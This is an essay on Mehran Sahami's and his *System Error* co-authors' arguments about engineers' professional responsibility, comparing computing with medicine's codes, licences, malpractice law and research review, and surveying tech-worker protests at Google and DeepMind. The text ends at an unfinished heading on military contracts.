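# Mehran Sahami on the Professional Responsibility and Ethics of Engineers and Technologists

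## Sahami's case for an ethic of responsibility in computing

Mehran Sahami, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argues that the people who design and build digital technology share responsibility for its effects on society, and that their education should prepare them for that responsibility. He once worked in the industry he now criticises. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, recruited him when the company was a start-up. Sahami's biography on the website of *System Error*, a book he later co-wrote, credits him as one of the inventors of email spam filtering. He returned to Stanford as a professor in 2007 but still has ties to the industry. The same biography lists him as a limited partner (roughly, a passive investor) in several venture capital funds and as an adviser to start-ups.

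Much of his work since then has concerned teaching. He helped redesign Stanford's undergraduate computing curriculum, and he is an instructor for an introductory programming course that nearly 1,500 students take each year. He has also chaired the Education Board of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional society for computing, according to Stanford HAI's *Mehran Sahami* page. He and a colleague led the joint ACM and IEEE Computer Society task force that wrote Computer Science Curricula 2013, international guidelines for college programmes. The guidelines list social issues and professional practice among the areas a computing degree should cover.

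In 2018 Sahami began teaching a course on computers, ethics and public policy with the philosopher Rob Reich and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, a former Obama administration official. In its later version, Ethics, Public Policy and Technological Change, every student completes a technical assignment, a policy memo and a philosophy paper. Reich recalled in a September 2021 interview, FutureEd's *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology's Future*, that computing students tended to be scared of the philosophy paper. Sahami added that a majority of the class said they had learned the most from it. The course led to a book, *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot*, which was published the same month.

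Sahami, Weinstein and Reich share the book's argument but stress different parts of it in public. Weinstein and Reich call for a professional ethic like that of medicine, while Sahami talks mostly about how companies should test their products, how universities should teach, and what governments should regulate.

A profession is an occupation whose members have expert knowledge that outsiders cannot easily check, and who owe the public something in return for its trust. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a law review article proposing to make AI engineering a profession, writes that in such fields a duty to public welfare must override business motives. Professional ethics consists of the duties that come with membership, unlike personal morals, which vary between colleagues, and company rules, which an employer can rewrite at will. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a useless drug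 can appeal to a duty that neither the doctor nor the hospital invented, while a programmer who refuses to ship a feature usually has little to appeal to beyond conscience and an employee handbook. Reich pointed to this gap at a public discussion in September 2021, saying that ethics inside a company has to go beyond the general counsel, a chief ethics officer and even an individual's morals, as summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021).

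### From optimisation to responsibility

The book's argument starts from what Reich, Sahami and Weinstein call the optimisation mindset. Engineers learn to take a problem, pick a quantity that stands for success, and maximise or minimise it, and the three think this habit spreads from work to the rest of life. In a summary of *System Error* for the Next Big Idea Club, they report that one of their Stanford colleagues tells students that everything in life is an optimisation problem. Their opening illustration is Soylent, a powdered meal replacement that the engineer Rob Rhinehart developed because he resented the time and money that eating took. He listed more than thirty nutrients, ordered them online, blended them and lived on the result for a month. Soylent delivered nutrients efficiently, but it left out pleasure, company and culture, which are most of why people eat dinner together.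 Reich, Sahami and Weinstein concede in the book's first chapter that nobody has to buy Soylent and that some people are glad of it. They worry about the same habit in products that people cannot avoid.

Engineers need something to measure when they optimise a product, and what they can measure is often only a proxy for what they want. In Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), Reich gives the example of Facebook, which aimed to connect people and measured its success mainly by the number of people on the platform. Sahami made a similar point at the Computer History Museum about time spent on a platform, which is easy to measure but may include time spent reading misinformation. He added that the gap between what people want and what they get widens as a technology grows. This is plausible because a rough measure does little damage when nobody relies on it, but a company that tunes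 its whole product to raise one number will find harmful ways to raise it as well as good ones.

Choosing the number also means choosing between values. An encrypted messaging service such as Signal protects privacy so thoroughly that even the police cannot read messages about a planned attack. Reich observed in Stanford News' *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* that technologists strike this balance on their own, though everyone else has a stake in it. Sahami similarly said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, published shortly before a January 2023 conference, that privacy is not absolute and that the political system has to settle conflicts between it and something like the protection of children. So under his ethic, engineers should notice the trade-off and bring it into the open, but not resolve it themselves. Until a legislature acts, however, the product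 has to ship with some setting, and whoever picks that setting makes the choice. Part of Sahami's answer is that a company should sometimes hold a technology back, which he admits is hard because technology moves faster than regulation.

Scale makes such choices matter. One person sharing personal details with friends has little effect, but a service that makes the details of a large fraction of humanity widely accessible takes away those people's privacy. Sahami wants engineers to think about this early, "not when we get to a billion people". A smaller case from the book is DoNotPay, an app by the Stanford graduate Joshua Browder that contests parking tickets. Browder calls the tickets a tax on the most vulnerable. Sahami and his coauthors reply that tickets also keep cars away from fire hydrants and out of disabled people's parking spaces, and help pay for city services. According to InApps,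 a profile of Browder cited in the book credited the app with defeating more than 160,000 tickets, worth $4 million to the cities concerned. The app had in effect turned one programmer's opinion about parking into policy without a vote by residents.

Sahami makes his most dramatic point about scale by comparing computing with nuclear physics. He opens his course with a photograph of the mushroom cloud over Nagasaki in 1945. Physicists released a physical power, he explained in early 2024 in Stanford News' *Mehran Sahami on AI and safeguarding society*, whereas computer scientists have released an informational one. He considers it at least as powerful because information affects how people make decisions, though he gives no measure for comparing the two. The comparison supports his main point, that those who make a power available cannot disclaim responsibility for its consequences. "AI by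 itself is not going to cause anything," he said in the same interview; people make the decisions. The comparison is less useful for deciding what an engineer should do on a given day. The Manhattan Project physicists worked for a government on a weapon, while an engineer who tunes a news feed works for a firm on a product with many uses. The harm from that product may be a slight shift in what millions of people believe, which is difficult to detect and harder to trace to anyone's code.

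The last step concerns training. Sahami told FutureEd that the number of computing majors at Stanford grew about fourfold in some fifteen years, and that many of the newcomers wanted to found a company but had no problem they wished to solve. He had met the same attitude in the late 1990s when, fresh from graduate school, he interviewed with a start-up founder who asked him no questions and announced that they were all going to be rich, a story he and his co-authors tell in the book. These are anecdotes, and from a campus unusually close to Silicon Valley's money. A course can help students who have never learned to ask whom a product might hurt, but it is much less clear that it changes what students want if they chose the field for the pay.

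Even if every step of this argument holds, it does not follow that engineers are the right people to hold responsible, because they may not be the ones choosing. In Slashdot's *New Book Warns CS Mindset and VC Industry are Ignoring Competing Values*, Weinstein himself spreads the blame across the optimisation mindset, a venture capital industry that puts growth ahead of understanding, and a government that has mostly given up on oversight. One commenter under the article objected that managers, not programmers, set the ethics. Another imagined a Twitter engineer whose boss wants a database operation to run faster. The engineer may have no way of knowing whether this is a repair, preparation for growth, or a way to collect more personal data.

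In Sahami's view, executives set the direction and engineers then make what he calls "very micro choices" about what exactly to optimise, and both kinds of decision carry values. This seems right, and it suggests that an ethic for engineers applies directly to the choice of measure, the test data and the default setting, but applies to the business model only where engineers can refuse the work.

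### Amazon's résumé-screening tool

In 2014 Amazon tried to automate the initial screening of job applications, and the book uses the attempt to show how these choices go wrong without anyone meaning harm. As Reich and colleagues describe the method, engineers collect the résumés of past applicants and note which of them the company hired. A machine-learning algorithm looks for patterns, such as phrases that appear often on the résumés of successful candidates. The resulting model then predicts how likely each new applicant is to be hired, and the company interviews those with the best prospects.

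Hiring here is optimised for resemblance to people who got the job before. This resemblance is a proxy for being good at the job, and it reflects whatever preferences the earlier recruiters had. Amazon's model favoured men. In an October 2021 podcast for Nonprofit Quarterly, Sahami said that it ranked résumés lower if they mentioned, say, a "women's soccer team" or named certain all-women's colleges.

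Amazon's staff found the bias and tried to remove it, but could not. Sahami explains that such a model consists of millions of numbers, adjusted together, and that a person looking at them cannot tell what they jointly do. In their written summary, the three authors emphasize a slightly different point, that Amazon could not rid the tool of all potential discrimination. The two accounts are compatible. An engineer can make a model ignore a particular word, but hobbies, colleges and turns of phrase also differ between men and women, and with so many parameters nobody can rule out that the model has relearned the old preference from those. Amazon scrapped the project, and Sahami counts it as good news that the company never deployed the tool at scale.

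*System Error* concludes, in a line reproduced in Goodreads' *System Error Quotes*, that the model failed but the process of analysing it, trying to repair it and abandoning it did not. The case supports a good part of the book's argument. The choice of target introduced a value judgement that no one had intended, technical skill did not help much, and a check before wide release prevented the damage.

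It is weaker evidence for a professional ethic, because nothing in these accounts indicates that the engineers acted from a sense of duty to the public. Sex discrimination in hiring is illegal in the United States, so a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would also have had reason to stop. Stopping was also fairly cheap, since this was an internal tool with no paying customers. A product that earns a lot of money and causes harm without breaking the law would be a much harder test.

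The outcome depended on Amazon, which chose to look for the bias, decided that a partial repair was not good enough, and could have decided otherwise without applicants ever finding out. Sahami raised this problem on the podcast when he asked about systems whose bias nobody detects. He wants audits, transparency, and a way for people to challenge an algorithm's decision about them. The book states bluntly that the public cannot leave auditing to the goodwill of companies and government agencies.

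### Making ethics everyone's job

Sahami's proposals for companies, which he set out in interviews between 2021 and early 2023, rest on a distinction between complying with the law and acting ethically. He told The Innovator that ethics is about trying to do the right thing whether or not the law requires it. He therefore thinks that appointing a chief AI ethics officer, as some companies have done, can backfire, because if the officer's job is to sign off on legal questions, everybody else can stop worrying. Reich also calls the chief ethics officer a mistake. Sahami's preferred model in 2021 was Hugging Face, a machine-learning start-up whose chief executive had said publicly that ethics should be the job of everyone in the company. That was a statement of intent, and Sahami did not name a product that Hugging Face had changed or withheld because of it.

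Sahami argues that a company should audit its system as part of every new deployment. At the Computer History Museum, he said that an error rate "is about human lives being affected". He added that a company should have guidelines for measuring a model before releasing it at scale, find out which groups the product serves and which it leaves out, and be ready to scrap a technology if prototypes show a fault that nobody can fix. He also thinks companies should keep studying how their products affect people after release, and be more self-critical than the industry is used to.

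Jennifer Schenker, who interviewed him for The Innovator, objected that if ethics is not one person's responsibility, it may end up being no one's. Sahami answered, "You get what you reward." Companies already evaluate and pay engineers for testing their software. If they treated audits the same way, engineers would take audits seriously. He added that managers might even reward a team for deciding not to release a product that was too risky or had too many bad consequences.

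The reply answers part of the objection. Duties shared across a workforce do tend to be neglected when nobody's pay or promotion depends on them, and Sahami's remedy addresses that. But it depends on managers, who set the pay and answer to investors. An engineer who audits carefully because the bonus scheme rewards it is following a company rule, and the company can change the scheme next year. A professional duty would hold even when the employer rewards the opposite, and the reply doesn't establish one.

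Readers of the book's first chapter should notice a further difficulty, which is that a company has to measure ethical work to reward it. Completed audits are easy to count, but the harm that a cancelled product would have done is nearly impossible to measure because it never happened. A firm that pays people per audit may therefore get many mediocre audits, which is the box-ticking that Sahami wants to avoid. This does not make the proposal a bad one, since paying a team for a well-argued decision to stop would be better than punishing it for a missed launch. But someone with some independence from the people who wanted the launch would still have to judge whether the argument was good.

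### Ethics throughout the degree

Sahami proposes to close the gap in training by teaching ethics within ordinary technical courses. "Ethics cannot be just a class on the side," he said in Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023), a report on a conference that he helped organise. Stanford's Embedded Ethics programme takes this approach, as do programmes elsewhere. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Harvard's in 2017 with four courses, and by spring 2023 it had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses. Speakers at the conference supported this approach, saying that students who take a separate ethics course just to meet a requirement are less likely to change how they work.

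Another, better reason is that ethical questions arise within technical work, as the joint Stanford course illustrates. Its students work with an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and try to make the predictions both accurate and fair. They also examine the very large amount of data that Stanford collects about them. In exercises like these, the ethical question arises when someone has to choose a measure, as *System Error* also argues.

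Enrolment figures and students' reports of what they learned cannot show whether graduates behave differently at work. Weinstein's experience suggests that a lack of knowledge is often not the problem. He told FutureEd that when the three taught a version of the course to people already working in the industry, the participants valued a place where they could question their leaders' choices without fear of retribution. They already faced plenty of dilemmas and worried about their promotions.

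### What the book asks of the profession

The book's last chapter takes up the profession itself, which teaching and company practice leave out. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer took the authors' overall demand to be that technology should do no harm, a phrase associated with medical ethics. Taken literally, that demand conflicts with the rest of their argument. If an encrypted messenger exposes some people to danger and an unencrypted one exposes others, every design does some harm, and the engineer needs a way to decide which harm to accept and who gets a say.

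The chapter's recommendations are therefore about procedure. According to a 2022 review in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, *System Error* calls for developers to discuss values in the early stages of any new technology, for professional societies to renew their efforts to make software engineering more of a profession, with stronger codes of ethics, and for universities to include this material in the training of technologists and would-be founders. The book acknowledges that a member who breaks the ACM's code of ethics for software engineers risks little more than expulsion from the ACM, and that attempts to license software engineers have so far failed.

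Weinstein told Nonprofit Quarterly that the aim was an ethic of responsibility like the one medical practitioners developed over generations. According to the same 2022 review, the book also uses the history of American medicine as an example of government regulation. It matters whether the professional ethic or the regulation changed medicine. Sahami and his coauthors do not seem to have worked out the institutional side in much detail. One Goodreads reader, who understood them to want something like an American Medical Association for programmers, complained that *System Error* says very little about who would run it.

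## Codes, oaths, licences and research review: the comparison with medicine

Weinstein and Reich both hold up medicine as a model. Weinstein focuses on doctors' attitude. In a 2021 interview with Amy Costello for Nonprofit Quarterly, he called cultivating a similar attitude among technologists the first pillar of a wider response, which also needs a technically literate government. Reich talks more about institutions. In Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview from June of that year, he points out that every hospital has an ethics committee. He also notes that someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot try it on the neighbours, because the Food and Drug Administration has to approve trials, whereas someone who trains an AI model there can release it to anyone.

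Reich's main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, woke from a nightmare wondering what would happen if Hitler had it, and helped bring biomedical researchers and their societies together. They adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. A few years later a researcher edited embryos anyway. Conferences disinvited him, journals refused his articles, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich says almost nobody can name an AI scientist who has suffered anything similar, and he suspects that someone who built a model that supposedly predicts criminality from a face would suffer no professional penalty. He may well be right about AI, but the CRISPR case is mixed evidence for what professional norms can do alone, because the moratorium did not prevent the experiment and the heaviest penalty came from a state.

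Reich also says that nobody can apply medicine's norms wholesale to AI. Part of the difficulty is that the comparison with medicine covers several arrangements that work in different ways. Reich (2022) listed the Hippocratic oath and licensing on a slide comparing the two fields. Doctors also face malpractice suits, and medical researchers need a committee's approval before they begin. Computing has codes of ethics and a little research review, but almost nothing like a medical licence or a malpractice suit.

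### Oaths and codes

The oath is probably the weakest of medicine's safeguards. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, notes that most medical schools do not require graduates to recite it. It also did not prevent the experiments of Nazi doctors, or the syphilis study that the US Public Health Service ran at Tuskegee from 1932. The Tuskegee researchers did not obtain consent from the Black men they studied or offer them the available treatment.

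People still propose oaths for AI. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) drafts a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some of its promises, such as not building deepfakes, are specific enough that an outsider could tell when an engineer had broken them. Others, such as using one's skills to improve human life, rule out very little, since most engineers presumably believe they already do that. Of the researchers D'Agostino interviewed, Nikolas Siafakas of the University of Crete wanted a single universal oath to give AI scientists common values, while Daniel Roy of the University of Toronto found the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide research. Wording an oath carefully or making it universal doesn't settle who would hear a complaint about a broken promise.

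A code of ethics at least has an organisation behind it. In June 2018 ACM (2018) adopted its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, the first revision since 1992. It makes the public good the paramount consideration. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid harm, be honest about a system's limitations, and collect no more personal information than they need. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. They should report dangers to their leaders and, if the leaders do nothing, consider blowing the whistle. Some of these rules are demanding, and a company that followed the one on unpredictable risks would release a good deal less machine learning.

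ACM addresses the Code to everyone in computing, including students, but requires a commitment only from its own members. A member who notices a breach "should consider" reporting it, and ACM may then take remedial action. As *System Error* acknowledges, ACM can do little more than expel a member. Programmers who never joined face no penalty from ACM.

An unenforced code may still be useful to someone who wants to refuse an order, although their boss can ignore it. Cherri Pancake, ACM's president at the time, wrote about the revision in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*. Her favourite response came from a young programmer: "Now I know what to tell my boss".

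*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers who had at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven dilemmas, such as whether to take work data home on a personal hard drive, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

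The Code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions, among students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who neither opened the Code nor stayed on the page for at least thirty seconds. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's diesel cars cut emissions only when it detected an official test. The paper's response counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code would have written the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

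None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case might work better than a list of principles. That is worth testing, but students who follow such news may already be more conscientious.

The null result is easy to overstate. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics, not with no appeal at all. A larger sample might have revealed a modest effect, and the participants reported what they would do, with no job at stake. In other fields, several studies have found fewer unethical decisions where there is a code, and others have found no effect. The experiment is decent evidence that handing developers a code accomplishes little, but it did not test the effect of a code that a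 licensing board enforces for decades. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had a code. Emerson Murphy-Hill, quoted in an NC State announcement (2018), still called it admirable for ACM to maintain one, and asked what else the profession could do.

In a letter titled *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, ACM member Simonelis complained that the draft Code asked computing specialists to ensure the public good though nobody had elected them, and to protect privacy though they were not lawyers. Two of the Code's drafters, Catherine Flick and Keith Miller, replied that he had misread it, and that lawyers and politicians often need help from people who understand complex systems. Their reply explains why engineers should advise, but it does not fully answer the complaint about elections. That complaint fits Sahami's own view that the political system should settle conflicts between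 values. When members of the public disagree about what is good for them, an engineer instructed to put the public good first cannot tell from that instruction whose side to take.

### Licences

Losing a medical licence is a far more serious penalty for a doctor than losing ACM membership is for a programmer. Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, describe licensing as part of a bargain in which the public lets a profession control who may practise. State medical boards investigate complaints and hold hearings, and they can fine doctors, suspend them or revoke their licences. When Loui and Miller wrote, Texas was the only state that licensed software engineers, and ACM opposed state licensing of individuals.

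*System Error* leaves open whether professional ethics or regulation improved medicine, and the history of the medical licence bears on that question. In Sharma's telling, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and even trained surgeons who dropped an instrument would pick it up and carry on without sterilising it again. Patients sued in unprecedented numbers. Physicians responded by campaigning for mandatory licences, and medical schools introduced entrance exams and longer courses. Doctors had known the Hippocratic oath for some two thousand years by then, so the lawsuits, rather than the oath, apparently prompted these changes. Licensing shares the credit for medicine's improvement with bacteriology, which arrived in the same period and gave doctors something much better to teach.

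Sharma wants AI engineers to follow the same path. Under her proposal, nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence from a federal board. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering, work with professional associations on detailed technical standards, and discipline engineers who failed to meet them. Universities would have to include safety and ethics in AI degrees.

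Sharma borrows one rule from civil engineering. After a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, an engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The profession's conduct committee disagreed, and held that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

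Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools developed in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. One review she cites examined 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals had already used some tools on patients. Licensing could plausibly have helped, because many of the faults were basic errors in training and testing that a competent examiner can recognise. It would less clearly help when skilled engineers build exactly what a company ordered. She answers that a professional rule gives them grounds to refuse. If the profession decided that publishing the most capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers publish one.

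Critics say licensing lets those already in a trade keep competitors out without improving the service. Sharma concedes much of this. She cites the finding that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and she accepts that doctors have used their boards to keep physicians scarce. But she argues that critics generalise from the worst cases, and that even the harshest accept licensing where customers cannot judge quality for themselves. She would also give non-practising members as many seats on the board as practising engineers, and have a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

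These precautions are sensible, but they depend on officials to appoint good board members, pay for investigations and resist lobbying. Sharma favours professional self-government because she thinks those same officials are too slow, too poorly informed and too close to industry to regulate AI by themselves. She could reply that supervising a board takes less technical knowledge than writing its standards, which seems true. But supervision takes no less money or independence, and she reports that state medical boards remain understaffed and poorly funded after more than a century.

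### Malpractice and customary care

Professional status can also protect defendants in court, which may surprise people who want engineers to face tougher standards. When a home buyer sues an inspector for missing a defect, jurors ask whether the inspector took reasonable care. Even if the inspector followed the industry's standard checklist, they may decide that the checklist was careless. In a malpractice suit against a doctor, jurors ask only whether the doctor followed practices that peers accept, and may not substitute their own opinion of those practices. American lawyers call this second standard "customary care", as *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* explains in Communications of the ACM.

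The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in *Software As a Profession* (2019) that professional status is a form of deference based on the hazards of the practice, not the virtue of the practitioner. Good doctors lose patients and good lawyers lose trials, so a jury that judged them by ordinary negligence would have too many chances to second-guess them. The Communications of the ACM column sets out his three-part test: bad outcomes must be inevitable, they must come from real uncertainty in the field's knowledge, and society must need the work done anyway. Electricians fail the test because they largely agree on how to wire a house safely. Software developers pass because any complex program is likely to contain faults that careful testing missed.

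American courts have so far disagreed. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal judge listed the marks of a profession, including a licence, a demanding code of ethics and a system of discipline, and found that software developers lacked them. Many people in computing concluded that they should acquire these before expecting recognition. The column argues that recognition should come first, because a code that reflected real practice would then help to define the custom by which juries judge developers, which would give developers a reason to read it. Sharma expects courts to keep refusing recognition until there is a licence. Her prediction looks safer given the 1992 decision, but the column better explains how a code could come to matter.

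The obvious drawback of deferring to customary care is that developers can use a careless industry custom as a defence, which the ordinary rule prevents. If most developers release early and repair later, a developer who does the same has a good defence. Choi himself has doubts about AI engineers, as opposed to traditional software developers, because their field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma reports these doubts and replies that the field should professionalise because it is immature.

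### Review before research begins

In the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB, must approve a study on human subjects before it starts. The Tuskegee study showed that researchers are poor judges of the risks they impose on others, and the board addresses this weakness because its members are people other than the investigators. Reich says it often takes a scandal, such as Tuskegee or the Nazi experiments, to make a profession or a government act. He would like AI to have a similar form of review before it has a comparable scandal.

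He asks what would have happened if researchers who collected photographs from the web to identify criminal tendencies had gone to such a board. "Perhaps it would have said no," he says. A fictional case study that ACM published with its Code gives reason to doubt this. A medical researcher named Quinn builds a tool that links genetic test results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts, and the ethics board approves the study because the data are anonymous or public. Quinn then proposes to publish the tool's source code, which might let outsiders identify the patients, and ACM warns that the board's members may lack the expertise to see this risk. A board might likewise have approved the use of the photographs because they were public. An IRB also focuses on protecting the people in a study, while the people most at risk from a crime-predicting model are those the police later use it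 on.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is an attempt to fill this gap. Applicants for AI research grants from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, must submit an ethics statement, and a panel that includes experts in anthropology, history, medicine and philosophy reviews the project's possible effects on society. In June 2022 Reich described it as a pilot project and said that members of its team had published their findings the previous December, along with ideas for using the method in industry. The review is enforceable because researchers who skip it cannot receive the grant. Unlike a licence, it doesn't require agreement on who counts as an AI engineer.

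In the same year a National Academies committee, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, recommended spreading this approach. According to Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022), the committee asked government funders to require every computing proposal to address social and ethical risks. It also asked journals and professional societies to require the same of published research, and institutions to give computer scientists access to experts from other fields. John Hennessy, a committee member who was also chairman of Google's parent company, gave the example of third-party cookies, which were meant to make online shopping easier but became a way to follow people around the web. He thinks their designers could have built in more privacy at the start if they had considered it.

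Hennessy also gives the best reason to expect less from early review in computing than in medicine. A vaccine may have side effects, but doctors use it for one purpose, whereas other people can use code for purposes its author never imagined. A panel can ask about likely misuse but will still miss a good deal. Review tied to grants also covers only work that needs a grant, so no such panel would have seen Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which the company funded itself.

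### Where the comparison breaks down

A doctor has a patient, and the patient's health gives doctors a common aim. Loui and Miller observe that most computing professionals work for an employer who may not even be the client, and that the eventual users are further removed still. The best reply to this contrast is that medicine alone is too narrow a comparison. Accountants are paid by the companies they audit, yet courts came to let outsiders who relied on a careless audit sue the accountant. Many doctors have employers too, and Sharma notes that a hospital cannot order a physician to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. This reply is convincing as long as the duty has legal force, because an engineer who cites a voluntary code to a manager may lose the job.

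Software often does a little harm to each of many people, and responsibility for that harm is often divided among many others. Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the harm is obvious. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, killed three patients and seriously injured three others. Its operators had followed standard procedures, its programmers had made serious errors, and its system engineers had left out the hardware safeguards of earlier versions. Sharma's rule about final approval would at least identify someone who had to answer for the whole machine. She would also require engineers to document their decisions, as doctors keep consultation notes, and let disciplinary tribunals hear complaints that courts would turn away. These measures depend on somebody noticing an injury, so they would do much less about a recommendation system that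 makes millions of people slightly worse informed.

Computing is open to anyone, and D'Agostino points out that AI researchers come from fields as different as agriculture and finance. Medicine was once open too, so this need not be permanent. Sharma would require a licence only for commercial work, exempting academic research and open-source projects. That avoids policing students, but it would also let unlicensed volunteers give away a model that reaches as many people as a company's product.

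The lack of an agreed standard of care seems the most serious difficulty, because licensing boards need one to discipline anybody and courts need one to apply customary care. Sharma replies that medicine also manages with incomplete knowledge. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and thousands of experts spent six years on one version of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which the profession has since revised many times. A minimum standard can be useful long before a complete one exists. Engineers could probably agree now that nobody should sell a diagnostic tool without testing it on patients outside its training data. They would find it much harder to agree on how far a news feed may favour posts that make people angry, and more technical expertise would not settle that question.

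## What technology workers can change from inside companies

An engineer who objects to a project can act without waiting for a licensing board or review panel, and Weinstein makes the fullest case that such action works. He said in an interview alongside Sahami, in College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, that technology companies are "in a war for talent" and that young technologists who take ethics seriously will change them "from below". He had said at the Computer History Museum that many people in the industry share the book's concerns but feel disempowered by their employers. He thinks staff can push a company away from harmful practices, especially if its conduct puts off recruits.

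This argument is mostly about costs. A company may lose no customers when its product hurts people, but it is worse off if it has to pay engineers extra to join or cannot fill its vacancies. This pressure can work even if only the workers who are hard to replace care about the harm.

Reich told Stanford HAI that tech workers can try to shape discussion inside their companies and bring ethical questions into product development. Sahami is warier. He told Nonprofit Quarterly that the people who make up Big Tech are mostly good, but that "we shouldn't have to count on the positive intent of an individual" or let a small group decide for everyone else. Weinstein has summed up *System Error* as an argument that everyone has agency, which includes employees but gives them no special authority.

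### Project Maven

Employees won their best-known victory at Google in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff petitioned against the project and several resigned. Management refused at first, then decided not to renew the contract. An organiser's account in New Socialist describes many separate efforts, including one at an office outside the United States, where staff decided ridicule was their best weapon and flooded the company's internal meme board.

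Signing a petition carries little risk for each employee, and even less when thousands sign, because a company can't easily punish them all. But the number of participants doesn't explain much about a protest's success by itself. On 1 November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out in fifty cities. Tarnoff recounts in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* that they were angry about a report that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package despite allegations of sexual harassment. They wanted a public report on harassment and an end to mandatory arbitration, which keeps employees' complaints out of court. A year later, Google had not met most of the demands, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Maven was perhaps an easier target because it was a single contract, and management could give in by letting it expire.

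After Maven, Google published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, so management could drop it whenever it wanted.

Google had also made it harder for staff to repeat the Maven protest. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, says it shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which staff had used to organise. Abdalla (2025), in *Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, finds that technology companies now retaliate more and sign contracts with clauses that forbid them to cancel under pressure from workers. A company bound by such a clause can truthfully tell its staff that it cannot cancel the contract.

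### Refusing, resigning and disclosing

An engineer who refuses a task risks losing their job, and a manager can often give the task to someone else. In April 2026 Google announced a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the next day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday. An engineer can refuse this way only until the leave runs out. DeepMind staff who want a union are asking for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which would give them by contract some of what doctors get from their profession. This right would protect the person who refuses, but it would stop a project only if enough people with the necessary skills used it.

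An employee who resigns loses the salary and any further say inside the company, and companies can usually absorb one departure, even a prominent one. Liz O'Sullivan left Clarifai, another company that worked on Maven, the day after its head, Zeiler, told staff that the company would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons. Fortune (2019) reported that Zeiler considered the Maven work consistent with the company's mission. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in July 2026 after months of urging stricter limits on the Pentagon deal, as Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026). DeepMind staff were still campaigning against military contracts that November.

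Liguori, who resigned in October 2026, seems to have achieved more because she also published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which bars them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account of the union drive, reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, including for people who have already signed it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) had described growing frustration with such restrictions among the London staff.

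An employee can disclose information without colleagues joining in. Disclosure works when the employee has evidence that outsiders lack and some of those outsiders have power over the company. The employee may face a lawsuit and the end of their career, depending on their contract and how far the law protects whistleblowers.

In 2021, Frances Haugen made public internal research from Facebook, her former employer. Sahami told College Board that the case illustrated the themes of *System Error*. In his reading, executives had seen the research and had to decide what to optimise and how to respond. He said Haugen's "ultimate point" was that society would not make the choices these companies make, so regulation is necessary.

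On this reading, an employee supplies evidence and leaves the decision to the political system. Haugen testified before a House subcommittee that December. But legislators can listen and do nothing. According to the article that introduces Sahami's interview, the next scandal often buries even revelations like hers.

### Military contracts from 2024 to 2026

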